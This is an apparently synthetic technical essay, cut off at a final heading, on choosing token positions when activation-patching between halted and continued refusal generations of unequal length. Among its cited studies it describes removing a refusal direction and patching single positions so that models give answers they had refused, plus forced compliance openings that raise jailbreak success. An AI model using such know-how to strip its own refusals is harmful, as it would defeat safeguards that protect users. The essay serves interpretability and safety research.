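# Choosing token positions for activation patching between halted and continued generations of different length

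## Activation patching and the problem of unequal lengths

Activation patching is a method for finding out which internal states of a neural network influence its output. An experimenter runs a language model on one text and saves some of the vectors it computes. The experimenter then runs the model on a second text, overwrites the corresponding vectors with the saved ones, and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two unfinished sentences, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a vector from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the model's prediction from Rome towards Paris, that vector carried information about the landmark. The technique and its close variants are also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

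Activation patching seems well suited to studying why a model stops partway through complying with a harmful request. A model trained to decline such requests occasionally begins to comply with one and then stops or turns to a refusal (a halted generation). Given the same request, or a closely matched one, it may instead carry on to the end (a continued generation). Copying states between the two runs could show what makes the model break off. However, patching requires corresponding positions, and a halted response is usually much shorter than a continued one, so most positions in the longer text have no obvious counterpart in the shorter. The experimenter therefore has to decide which position supplies a state and which receives it. Few published experiments patch between responses that halted and continued spontaneously. Most of the relevant evidence comes from similar designs, such as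 those using pairs of prompts or pairs of finished answers.

### States, attention and the cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes the tokens through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in several of the models discussed here). At every token position it maintains a vector, the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this vector as a shared channel that each component of each layer reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token. The vector at position 9 therefore produces the prediction for position 10, and this offset is easy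 to get wrong when choosing where to patch.

Each layer contains an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a mask sets the weight on every later position to zero (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A state at position $p$ therefore depends only on the tokens from 0 to $p$, and a patch at position $p$ can change only that position and later ones.

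Attention works through keys and values. From each position's vector, every layer computes a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Earlier keys and values stay fixed as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write them as

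$$K_j = R_j\,\bar{h}_j W_K, \qquad V_j = \bar{h}_j W_V,$$

where $\bar{h}_j$ is the normalised residual stream at position $j$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed weights, and $R_j$ is a rotation that encodes the position number. The cache adds no information to the residual stream. But it does determine how far a patch reaches. If the experimenter overwrites the vector at position $p$ after layer 15, the keys and values of that position change in layers 16 and up, while those in the lower layers still come from the original text. Later tokens read a mixture of the two, which the model might never produce on ordinary text.

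The experimenter has to pick positions even when the two texts are equally long, because the states at all positions of any one layer already fix the next-token distribution. Overwriting a whole layer therefore just replays the donor's text from that layer on. Qasim and colleagues derive this from the architecture, and in patching tests on models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters they found zero divergence between patched and original outputs at every layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives much the same reason for patching the residual stream at a single position, the last token before the model's choice.

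### One patch, and what each direction tests

The donor run supplies the state, and the recipient run receives it.

1. Run the model on the donor text and save the residual stream at the chosen layer and position.
2. Run the model on the recipient text without any change, and record the outcome.
3. Run it on the recipient text again, overwrite the residual stream at the chosen position with the saved vector, and let the later layers and positions compute as usual.
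4. Compare the outcome with that of the unpatched recipient run.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale. If $M$ is the outcome measure, the normalised effect is

$$E = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on $M$, and a value of 1 means the recipient run scores like the donor run. The scale works only if the donor and recipient differ on $M$ before patching. This condition fails more often than one might expect with halted and continued generations, as the discussion of outcome measures below shows.

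Suppose the behaviour of interest is the halt. Patching from the halted run into the continued run, called denoising, tests whether the copied state is enough, in that context, to produce a halt. Patching from the continued run into the halted run, called noising, tests whether the halt still occurs when the halted run's own state at that position is replaced. The two experiments can give completely different results, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two toy circuits.

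A halt could depend on an AND gate, where the model breaks off only if a state at one position marks the topic as forbidden and a state at another marks a convenient place to stop. Copying either state alone into the continued run doesn't stop it, because the other condition is still missing, but overwriting either state in the halted run prevents the halt. A halt could also depend on an OR gate, where two positions hold duplicate refusal signals and either is enough to stop the model. Copying one signal into the continued run then stops it, but removing one from the halted run has no effect because the other still triggers the halt. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a position is irrelevant.

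Real models fall between these extremes. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which researchers disabled a component and backup components made up for about 70% of its effect, so noising often understates a component's contribution without hiding it altogether. They also warn that in denoising, a state taken from a late layer already contains the results of everything below it. If copying a layer-25 state produces a halt, the decision may have formed in layer 10, or at an earlier token before attention carried it forward.

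### An invented pair of runs

Suppose a model treats jam recipes as forbidden, and the prompt is "Write a recipe for plum jam." Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, though real tokenisers split text less neatly, the prompt has seven tokens. Three template markers open the user's turn, close it, and open the model's turn, so the prompt and markers together fill positions 0 to 9.

| Positions | Halted run | Continued run |
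|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | the prompt and its markers | the same |
| 10–13 | Here is the recipe | the same |
| 14–21 | , but I cannot share it . *end-of-turn token* | for plum jam . Wash the plums and |
| 22–49 | (no tokens) | take out the stones . Boil them with sugar for an hour . Stir often , then pour the hot jam into clean , dry jars . *end-of-turn token* |

Tokens 0 to 13 form the shared prefix, and the divergence point is position 14. The halted run ends at position 21 and the continued run at position 49. Since attention is causal, the two runs have identical states at every layer from position 0 to 13. They diverged because the model gave some probability to both a comma and "for" at position 13, and random sampling picked a different one in each run.

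In a second version of the pair, the halted run is unchanged, but the continued run answers a longer prompt, "Write a recipe for plum jam for my cooking class this week." The six framing tokens shift every later token by six positions. "Here is the recipe" now occupies positions 16 to 19, and the continued run diverges from the halted text at position 20 and ends at 55. These opening words are a matched response prefix because they are the same in both runs but follow different prompts. Their states now differ between the runs because attention has carried information from the framing tokens into them.

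An alignment map is the rule that settles which donor position goes with which recipient position. Write $m(r)$ for the donor position that supplies the state for recipient position $r$. A patch at layer $\ell$ then sets

$$h^{(\ell)}_{r}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_{m(r)}(\text{donor})$$

for each $r$ in the set of positions that the experimenter has chosen. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same device, a function from an index in the target prompt to an index in the reference prompt, and notes that patching conventionally uses prompts with the same structure, where the correspondence is straightforward. For two texts of equal length and matching form, $m(r) = r$. For the matched response prefix in the second jam pair, with the halted run as donor, $m(r) = r - 6$ for positions 16 to 19. Beyond the prefix there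 is no such formula. The word "sugar" at position 30 of the first continued run has no counterpart in the halted text, and any map that assigns it one builds in a guess about what corresponds to what.

### How studies avoid the problem

Most patching studies avoid this choice by using pairs of prompts with equal length. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping a key phrase for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, keeps the token count of each example's input and output the same in the original and altered prompts.

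Where the material doesn't allow this, researchers discard examples of unequal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines whether models guess a drug's properties from the form of its name. Its prompts come in sets of four, ranging from a wholly real name to a wholly invented one. The study keeps a set only if its four names have the same number of tokens as each other, and its four full prompts do too. It also requires the wholly real and wholly invented versions to differ by more than 0.1 in probability. 168 sets pass both filters.

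This kind of exclusion can remove a whole class of cases. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how models recover from prompts damaged by deleting words, replacing words, scrambling spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences. Its patching needs token-aligned sequences, so in the pretrained models it covers only the prompts with replaced words or scrambled spelling. Word deletion was one of the two most harmful kinds of damage in the paper's accuracy tests, but it has no patching result in those models.

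The loss would be far worse for halted generations, because the difference in length is part of the phenomenon. In the jam pair, 8 tokens follow the shared prefix in one run and 36 in the other. A filter for equal length would keep only unusually long refusals and unusually short answers, and there are few halted generations to start with. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 8,512 refusals from seven open models, with each model always choosing its most probable token, and found 31 that opened as if complying and declined later. In 29 of those, the refusal came before any of the requested content, typically right after an offer to help, and it began a median of 22 tokens into the response. The count may miss responses that gave half an answer and then stopped, because Howard and colleagues capped responses at 128 tokens and started from responses that a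 panel of judge models had labelled as refusals. Even if the true number were several times larger, an equal-length filter would leave very few pairs.

Padding keeps more of the data. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) divides each prompt into segments and adds filler tokens to the left of the shorter version of each segment until the lengths match. The filler can itself change the model's answer, and the study discards samples in which the absolute logit difference exceeds 5 after alignment. In the jam pair, the halted response would need 28 filler tokens to match the continued one. A model would probably not process the refusal the same way with that much filler around it.

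Another way to avoid unequal lengths is to compare two models on the same text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) runs a base model and its preference-tuned version on the same token sequences and copies one layer's states from one model into the other. Every position then has an exact counterpart, whatever the length of the response. Such a patch can show where tuning altered the model's relative preference for a good completion over a bad one, but not why the same model stopped on one occasion and continued on another.

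Truncation pairs the tokens of two texts by index until the shorter text ends. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies it to reward models, which give each completion a single score and are used to train language models. The software takes the output of one attention or MLP component across the whole donor sequence, cuts it to the recipient's length, and copies it position by position. Nadaf considers this the right treatment for two completions of the same prompt. The copying is harmless over the prompt itself, but it continues past the divergence point.

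In the first jam pair, truncation copies 22 states from the halted run into the continued run. Those at positions 0 to 13 replace identical states and have no effect. The other eight replace the states of "for plum jam. Wash the plums and" with those of ", but I cannot share it." and the end-of-turn token. If the model then halts, the patch has more or less supplied the refusal, so the experimenter learns little about what caused it. In the opposite direction, the last 28 states of the continued run go unused, and the end-of-turn token at position 21 receives the state of "and". Index matching works even worse on the second jam pair, where it places the states of the halted run's "Here is the recipe" on "class this week." inside the other run's prompt.

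Truncation may also have shaped one of Nadaf's own results. On one pair of completions from the helpfulness data, patching the first MLP moved the reward by 30.31 units, while patching the last few MLPs had almost no effect, although those MLPs contribute most when the score is broken down by component. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the change, but that is hard to accept for the very last MLP because no later layer remains to compensate. Truncation could also produce this result. The model computes the reward from the final token, so if the donor completion is shorter, the patch ends before that token, and changes the last layer makes at earlier positions cannot affect the score. Whether this happened depends on which completion was longer, but a near-zero effect under truncation can come from the alignment map rather than from the component being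 tested.

### Measuring whether a run halts

Many refusal studies reduce the outcome to a single number at the start of the response. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, define a margin between two lists of opening tokens:

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ at the first response position. The set $\mathcal{R}$ holds refusal openers such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I'm", and $\mathcal{C}$ holds compliance openers such as "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here". Foo and Lee fixed both lists before they intervened on any model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the logit difference between the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token, and normalises it as described above. The measure is appealing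 because it takes one forward pass, involves no random sampling, and detects small shifts.

The logit margin at the first response token can't detect a halt in mid-response. In the jam pair, the logits for that token come from position 9, and a patch at position 10 or later cannot change them because later positions do not affect earlier ones. Both runs also start from the same prompt and so have the same margin, which makes the denominator of the normalised effect zero. Classifying the runs by their opening words would also count the halted run as compliance, since both begin with "Here".

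A patch that moves the margin may not change the rest of the response. Foo and Lee removed a refusal-related direction from the residual stream of four audio language models, and the margin fell by between 5.56 and 7.69 in each. The share of refusals that turned into harmful answers was 0.75 in one model, 0.49 and 0.10 in two others, and zero in the fourth. The margins and the written answers come from separate runs, however, and two of the more resistant models started from higher margins. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found the opposite mismatch in a coding model that they had fine-tuned on harmful data. Of 32 requests on which the model's initial probability of refusing was above 0.9, 22 still ended in harmful content. This damaged model is an unusual case, and its responses went from refusal to compliance, whereas a halted generation goes from compliance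 to refusal, but the result shows that the opening of a response can have limited influence on the rest.

A better measure for a halt is the share of resampled continuations that halt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) developed a version of this measure in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, let the model regenerate the rest 10 times from every cut, and scored how far each final response complied. To adapt this to patching, one can run the recipient text up to a chosen position with the patch in place, keep the resulting cache, and sample many continuations from it. In the second jam pair, for example, one could copy the halted run's state at position 13 into position 19 of the continued run, sample from position 20 onwards, and count the halts. If 5% of continuations halt without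 the patch, 45% halt with it, and 85% halt when sampled from the donor's own prefix, the normalised effect is (45 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 0.5.

The share takes more compute and is noisy. With a true rate near one half, its standard error is about 0.16 for 10 samples and 0.05 for 100. The experimenter also needs to define a halt before the experiment. An end-of-turn token is not enough to identify one, because a completed recipe also ends with that token. A compliance score like the one Yamaguchi and colleagues used measures how much help a response gives, so the experimenter needs a separate label for whether the text broke off. Incoherent output also needs its own label, because a patch that merely damages the model can cut a recipe short too.

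## What changes when a state is moved to a different position

In the second jam pair, each state of "Here is the recipe" has to move six positions to the right to reach its counterpart in the continued run. Attention depends on position numbers, and a copied state may carry its number from the donor run. The state also depends on the text that came before it in that run. Software can correct the position number exactly, but it can't correct for the earlier text in the same way.

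Most measurements of what changes when a state is moved come from engineering work on cache reuse, in which a system computes the keys and values of a passage once and pastes them into later prompts to save time. The mechanics are the same as in a patching experiment, but the aims differ. Designers of cache reuse systems want the pasted passage to behave as if the model had read it in place, whereas a patching experiment copies a state because it differs from the one it replaces.

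### Rotary position encoding

Many current language models encode position by rotation, a method that Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. To look up earlier tokens, each token has a query, a vector that the attention head compares with their keys. The head splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $p$ it turns pair $j$ by the angle $p\,\omega_j$:

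$$R(p\,\omega_j) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos p\,\omega_j & -\sin p\,\omega_j \\ \sin p\,\omega_j & \cos p\,\omega_j \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each pair rotates at its own fixed speed $\omega_j$. The fastest usually turns one radian per token, and the slowest turns a tiny fraction of that. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length.

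The attention score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $i$ is their dot product, summed over the pairs:

$$s_{t,i} = \sum_j \big(R(t\,\omega_j)\,q^{(j)}\big)^{\top} R(i\,\omega_j)\,k^{(j)} = \sum_j q^{(j)\top} R\big((i-t)\,\omega_j\big)\,k^{(j)}.$$

The second step works because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and the angles of successive rotations add. Only the difference $i-t$ remains, so the positions of the two tokens affect the score only through the distance between them. The model does not rotate the values.

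### Residual-stream patches and cache patches

A residual-stream patch needs no positional correction in these models, because the rotation happens inside attention, after the layer has projected the residual stream onto keys and queries. Suppose the experimenter writes the donor's vector from position $m(r)$ into recipient position $r$. The next layer then computes the key

$$K_r = R_r\,\bar{h}_{m(r)} W_K,$$

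where $R_r$ applies the rotation for position $r$ to every pair. The donor supplies the content and the recipient's index supplies the rotation. The same holds for the query at $r$ and for all the layers above.

GPT-2, an older design, adds a learned position vector to each token embedding at the input, so patching its residual stream can also copy some of the donor's position information.

A cache patch copies the keys and values themselves. The donor's key already contains the rotation $R_{m(r)}$, and the experimenter has to turn it by the difference between the two positions:

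$$K'_r = R_{r-m(r)}\,K_{m(r)}.$$

The correction is exact because $R_{r-m(r)}R_{m(r)} = R_r$. In *KVBoost*, Unnikrishnan (2026) gives the example of a key cached at position 50 and reused at position 1,050, which needs a rotation of 1,000 positions. When an alignment map stretches one response to the length of another, the difference between old and new positions varies from token to token, so each key needs its own rotation.

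In the first jam pair, position 17 of the halted run holds "cannot" and position 29 of the continued run holds "with". Suppose an experimenter copies the cached key of "cannot" to position 29. The next token, "sugar" at position 30, should find that key 1 token back. Without the correction, its score is computed as if the key were 30 − 17 = 13 tokens back. The key is missing 12 positions of rotation, which is a different angle for each pair of dimensions. The scores below assume that the query and key pairs have length 1 and point the same way before any rotation.

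| Speed (radians per token) | Error in angle (radians) | Score at the true distance, 1 | Score at the apparent distance, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.97 | −0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.012 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slow pair hardly changes. Angles wrap around, so a larger error in radians can do less damage than a smaller one. An error of 12 radians is almost two full turns and leaves the fast pair only 0.57 radians from where it should be. An error of 3 radians is nearly half a turn and reverses the sign of the score. A short move can therefore distort attention as badly as a long one.

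Not all software stores rotated keys. The system in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) stores them unrotated and applies the rotation for the new position when it reuses them. If an experimenter also applied the correction above, the keys would be wrong by the same offset that the correction should remove. A quick test is to copy a run's own cached key back to the same position, with a rotation of zero, and then to move a key away and back. Neither should change the output, apart from rounding.

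Cache patches also leave more of the computation to the recipient. A residual-stream patch at position $r$ can change the model's prediction at $r$, while an edit to the stored keys and values affects only the tokens that read them later. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used this difference to separate what a fine-tuned model stores about a prompt from what it does while writing the answer. They copied caches between a base model and fine-tuned versions of it on the same text, so no key changed position. One fine-tuned version refused harmless requests, and its prompt cache was largely enough to make the base model refuse too. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly didn't transfer. The refusal result shows that cached states can carry a tendency to refuse, but because it compares two sets of weights, it doesn't establish that a halted run's cache would stop a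 continued run of the same model.

One of their models, Qwen3.5-4B, uses linear attention in 24 of its 32 attention layers. Linear attention compresses earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size instead of keeping a key for each token, so those layers have no separate key for "cannot" to copy or rotate. A residual-stream patch still works in those layers.

### Earlier text that travels with the state

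The correction fixes the key's position but leaves its content unchanged. In the second jam pair, the model computed the halted run's state for "recipe" from a prompt that never mentioned a cooking class. At position 19 of the continued run, that state lacks whatever the framing words would have added and keeps whatever the model computed without them. The copied value has the same problem, and *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that values have no position-only correction.

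The main problem with cache reuse is missing context, because the system encodes each passage alone. Deleting a passage from a finished cache leaves unwanted context behind. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the entries for later tokens already contain information from the deleted text, so removing only the passage's own entries can fail completely. A state copied between a halted and a continued run usually has both problems, missing context from the recipient and leftover context from the donor. Some of that leftover context is what a patching experiment studies, because it may include the reason for the halt, but a full-state patch also brings whatever else the state carries from the donor's earlier text.

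Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, work out the error exactly for the first layer. Take a token in a passage that the system encoded without the passages before it. For one attention head, the difference between reading the full text and reusing the cache is

$$o^{\text{full}} - o^{\text{reuse}} = \alpha\,(o^{\text{cross}} - o^{\text{own}}) + (o^{\text{own}} - o^{\text{reuse}}).$$

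Here $\alpha$ is the share of the token's attention that would go to the missing passages, and $o^{\text{cross}}$ is the head's output from attending to them. The term $o^{\text{own}}$ is the head's output from attending to the shared opening and the token's own passage at their proper positions. The first part of the error is the missing content. The second part arises because the system encoded the passage at a position closer to the shared opening than its final one.

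Rotating the finished key corrects the key's own rotation exactly, but it doesn't undo that second part, because the old distances have already influenced the information the token received from earlier tokens. In the halted jam run, "recipe" at position 13 is 12 tokens after "Write", but from position 19 of the continued run the distance is 18.

#### How large the remaining error is

In three models with 9 to 70 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues replaced a span in the middle of long prompts, kept the text after it, and compared that text's old cached states with freshly computed ones. The cosine similarity between old and new values, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.68 to 0.75 just after the replaced span and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the text. For keys with corrected positions, it rose from 0.90–0.94 to 0.994–0.997 over the same distance. States therefore carry the most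 donor-specific context soon after the point where two texts differ. The matched response prefix in the second jam pair starts only four tokens after the last framing word, so its states could differ considerably, though the figures from long prompts don't apply to it directly.

High similarity doesn't make a state safe to move. Yang and colleagues also tested recomputing a few extra blocks of tokens. When they chose the blocks that received the most attention, the share of continuations that exactly matched a full recomputation rose from 81–87% to 95–97%. These blocks were deep in the retained text, where the old states were nearly correct. Recomputing random blocks or blocks near the edit gave no consistent gain.

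The layer matters as well. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Kamera*, define the missing context as the keys and values of a passage $B$ computed after an earlier passage $A$, minus those of $B$ computed alone:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{KV}(B \mid A) - \mathrm{KV}(B \mid \varnothing).$$

Relative to the size of the states, this difference grew from 0.08 in the shallow layers to 0.49 in the deep ones. Replacing $A$ with neutral filler of the same length did not reduce the difference, so it came from the content of $A$, not the shift in position. A late-layer patch therefore probably carries more information from the donor's earlier text than an early-layer patch.

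The two studies disagree about how much this affects behaviour on text. On a two-page document task, Ma and colleagues found that reuse left accuracy unchanged at 0.57 on questions that needed one page, but on questions that combined both pages, accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.28 to 0.15 in another. They found this effect with images and video, but not with two paragraphs of ordinary text. Peng and colleagues used only text and found that reuse with corrected positions lost 19% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

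Part of that contrast comes from how Peng and colleagues selected questions. They kept only those that the model answered correctly with the full text and incorrectly without it, so the score could only fall. Their prompts also held 13 or more passages, and *DARIC* (2026) reports that the error in reused caches grows with the number of separately encoded passages. A patch between two short responses seems closer to the two-paragraph case, so its error may be smaller, but neither study tested moving single states between responses.

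#### States that fit their surroundings

Peng and colleagues also found that a state taken from the correct run can work less well than an approximate one. They started from a prompt made of separately encoded passages and repaired only the passage that contained the answer. They either inserted the keys and values that this passage has when the model reads the whole prompt normally, or recomputed the passage on top of the flawed cache. Recomputing recovered a larger share of questions in all seven combinations of model and dataset, by 0.13 to 0.38, and four of the seven differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The median relative distance between the recomputed states and the normal ones was still 0.23 to 0.30.

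A state probably works best with the keys and values it was computed from. Inserting the normal states raised the share of correct answers by 0.11 when the earlier passages stayed flawed, and by 0.25 when those passages had their normal states too. This makes a null patching result harder to interpret, because a halted run's state may hold a refusal signal and still fail to stop the recipe when it is placed among states from a different history. The problem should be smaller for a residual-stream patch in an early or middle layer than for a cache patch across all layers, since the layers above the residual-stream patch can still combine the copied vector with the recipient's own context.

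The opposite can also happen, with leftover context producing an effect. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", followed by an order's status. The models computed the right action while reading and stored it at a few later tokens. When Li replaced the states at those tokens with states for the opposite conclusion, the decision followed the copied states rather than the status still written in the prompt. In the main models, copying the eight most influential positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the change in decision, while copying eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. A replication on two other model families gave a weaker contrast, 0.95 against 0.48.

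If copying the state at the token "recipe" makes the continued run halt, the cause may be an inference the model made while processing the donor's prompt, possibly unrelated to the word "recipe".

### When the hook fires

Experimenters usually apply a residual-stream patch with a hook, a function that runs every time a chosen layer produces its output. Generation begins with prefill, in which the model processes all the existing text in one pass and fills the cache. Decoding follows, in which the model processes one new token per pass and reads everything earlier from the cache. The hook runs in both stages unless the experimenter prevents it.

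The patch should act only during prefill. Suppose the recipient text is the second continued run up to position 19, and the hook overwrites the state at that position after layer 15. The cache then holds the altered keys and values of the higher layers, so the patch still affects later tokens without being applied again.

If the hook fires during decoding, it writes the state of "recipe" over position 20, then over position 21, and so on. Above layer 15, the model loses its own representation of each word it has just produced. A response may then break off because this repeated overwriting has disrupted generation, so the experiment no longer tests whether one state at one position can cause a halt.

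During decoding, the layer's output covers a single token, so a hook that indexes position 19 will normally crash. A hook that indexes the last position, often written as −1, will run without an error and overwrite the layer's output for every new token, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) prevents this by having the hook do nothing when the input is one token long. That rule suits the study, which patches whole prompts, but it can fail for a patch in mid-response. If the cache already holds positions 0 to 18 and the model processes position 19 alone, the hook skips the patch because the input is one token long. Removing the hook after its first use, or checking the absolute position, avoids both mistakes.

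The study's results warrant more caution than its hook. Senthil Kumar copied prompt states between runs of the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and reports that patches restored 14% to 58% of the answers that had failed in one mode, depending on the model and the type of instruction. In the paper's printed templates, however, the reasoning-mode prompt is identical to the start of the other prompt, which only adds an empty reasoning block at the end. The patches stop at the end of the shorter prompt, so under causal attention they should have replaced states with equal ones, apart from rounding. Restoration rates were also almost the same for attention, MLP and residual-stream patches, which would make sense if small numerical differences had changed the course of the long generations. A run that copies the recipient's own states back into it would show whether such differences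 are enough to restore the answers.

The timing of a cache patch also matters. If the experimenter processes the whole continued recipe and then replaces the key and value at position 29, the states at positions 30 to 49 already depend on the original entries. Li tested this kind of edit by refreshing only the stored states of the changed order status. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered −0.028 of the change in decision, effectively nothing, while recomputing everything after the status recovered all of it. The experimenter can avoid this problem by stopping at position 29 and editing the cache before processing position 30.

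Even then, the model predicts the token at position 30 from its pass over position 29, which ran before the edit. If the model samples from there, its first new token reflects the unpatched run, and the edit can influence only later tokens.

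## Patching at the last shared token

Patching at the last token that two responses share avoids the problem of their different lengths, because the responses diverge only after that token and neither has ended yet. But the patch has no effect if the same model produced both responses from the same prompt, because the activations at that token are already identical.

This follows from causal attention, one layer at a time. Suppose both runs have the same tokens from position 0 to $p$. The input vectors at those positions match, because they depend only on the tokens and their positions. If the outputs of layer $\ell$ match at positions 0 to $p$, so do those of layer $\ell+1$, because the model computes each of them from matching inputs with the same weights. Therefore

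$$h^{(\ell)}_i(\text{halted}) = h^{(\ell)}_i(\text{continued}) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every } i \le p.$$

*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) trains probes on states recorded during maths problems. It relies on this when it cuts long solutions at a length limit, because the cut leaves every recorded state unchanged.

In the first jam pair, copying the state of "recipe" from one run to the other therefore replaces a vector with an identical one. The runs diverge only because the next token is sampled at random. The state may affect how likely a halt is, but its effect is the same in both runs.

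A careless comparison can make a patch with no effect appear to work. Suppose 30% of continuations from position 13 halt. An experimenter picks a run that continued, copies in the state from a run that halted, and samples 100 new continuations. About 30 of them halt, while the original run did not, so the patch appears to work. But sampling 100 continuations without the patch would also give about 30 halts. The baseline therefore has to be the halt rate across resampled, unpatched continuations, not the outcome of the original run.

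A training method failed for the same reason. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) fine-tunes models so that an adversarial addition to a prompt no longer changes their internal states. This requires the states to differ before training. A forced opening to the response comes after the prompt, so the attention patterns over the prompt are bitwise identical with and without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, forced openings raised compliance by 52 percentage points before training, and by 50 and 46 points after two kinds of state-matching. Training the output distribution along the forced opening, where the runs do differ, brought the increase to zero, though this method also trained on some refusals, which probably helped.

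In practice, the states are identical only up to rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on how many requests the software processes together. The AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different completions (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 runs agreed on the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens" and 8 with "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 completions were identical. A donor state saved during generation can differ in the same way from one recomputed in a single pass, so it is safer to recompute both runs with the same batch size and settings.

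Runs from the same prompt end differently fairly often, at least for outright refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds per temperature. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. Even when the model always took its most probable token, 5% to 12% flipped, which the paper attributes to rounding and to errors by the judge model.

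With such pairs, any difference in the states must come from the response tokens. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* sampled 100 responses per model to one jailbreak prompt and trained linear classifiers on the states at early response positions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the classifiers predicted well whether a response would comply. They did much worse in Mistral-7B, where the outcomes were imbalanced. But because the prompt was the same every time, each state depends only on the response tokens so far, and the classifiers may have done little more than recognise the opening words. Comparing them with a classifier trained on those words alone would show whether the states improve the prediction.

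### When the prompts differ

The patch can have an effect when the same response prefix follows two different prompts. In the second jam pair, the last shared token is "recipe". Copying its state from one run to the other tests whether that state carries prompt information that affects halting.

Before patching, the experimenter should resample continuations from both prefixes and compare how often they halt. If 30% halt from one prefix and 29% from the other, it was mostly chance that one run halted and the other continued, and there is almost no difference for the patch to transfer. In the earlier worked example, 85% halt from the donor's prefix and 5% from the recipient's, so there is a large difference to transfer.

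Part of any effect may still come from the next token alone. The model predicts that token directly from the state at "recipe". If the experimenter patches after the last layer, the prediction becomes exactly the donor's, and nothing else changes, because no further layer turns the patched vector into keys and values. The halt rate is then

$$\sum_w P_{\text{donor}}(w)\, H_{\text{recipient}}(w),$$

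where $P_{\text{donor}}(w)$ is the probability that the donor run gives to next token $w$, and $H_{\text{recipient}}(w)$ is the share of continuations that halt once $w$ follows the recipient's own prefix. In the worked example, the patch raised the halt rate from 5% to 45%. If a comma always led to a halt in the recipient and "for" never did, a patch that raised the comma's probability from 5% to 45% would explain the whole rise. To look for a more lasting influence, the experimenter can force the same next token with and without the patch. If the patched run still halts more often after "for", later tokens must have read something from the patched position.

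A null result is weak evidence that the difference between the prompts doesn't matter. The patch changes only one position, so later tokens can still attend to all the others, including "for my cooking class this week" and the unpatched words "Here is the". If the framing words keep the recipe going, they can still do so after the patch because their keys and values remain in the cache.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found something similar when it steered the rhyme of a couplet by changing the state either at the last word of the first line or at the newline after it. Steering at the last word worked in all the models, but steering at the newline worked in only some, and its effect in those was somewhat weaker. The paper conjectures that some information goes directly from the unsteered last word to positions after the newline.

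With refusals, the result can depend on the direction of the patch. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), a late-layer patch at one position was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B give an answer it had been refusing to give. The reverse patch made the model worse at answering but did not bring back the refusal. These were complete refusals rather than halts, but the AND gate described earlier would produce the same asymmetry. Patching a window of positions would block some of the routes around a single-position patch.

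### The first token on which two models disagree

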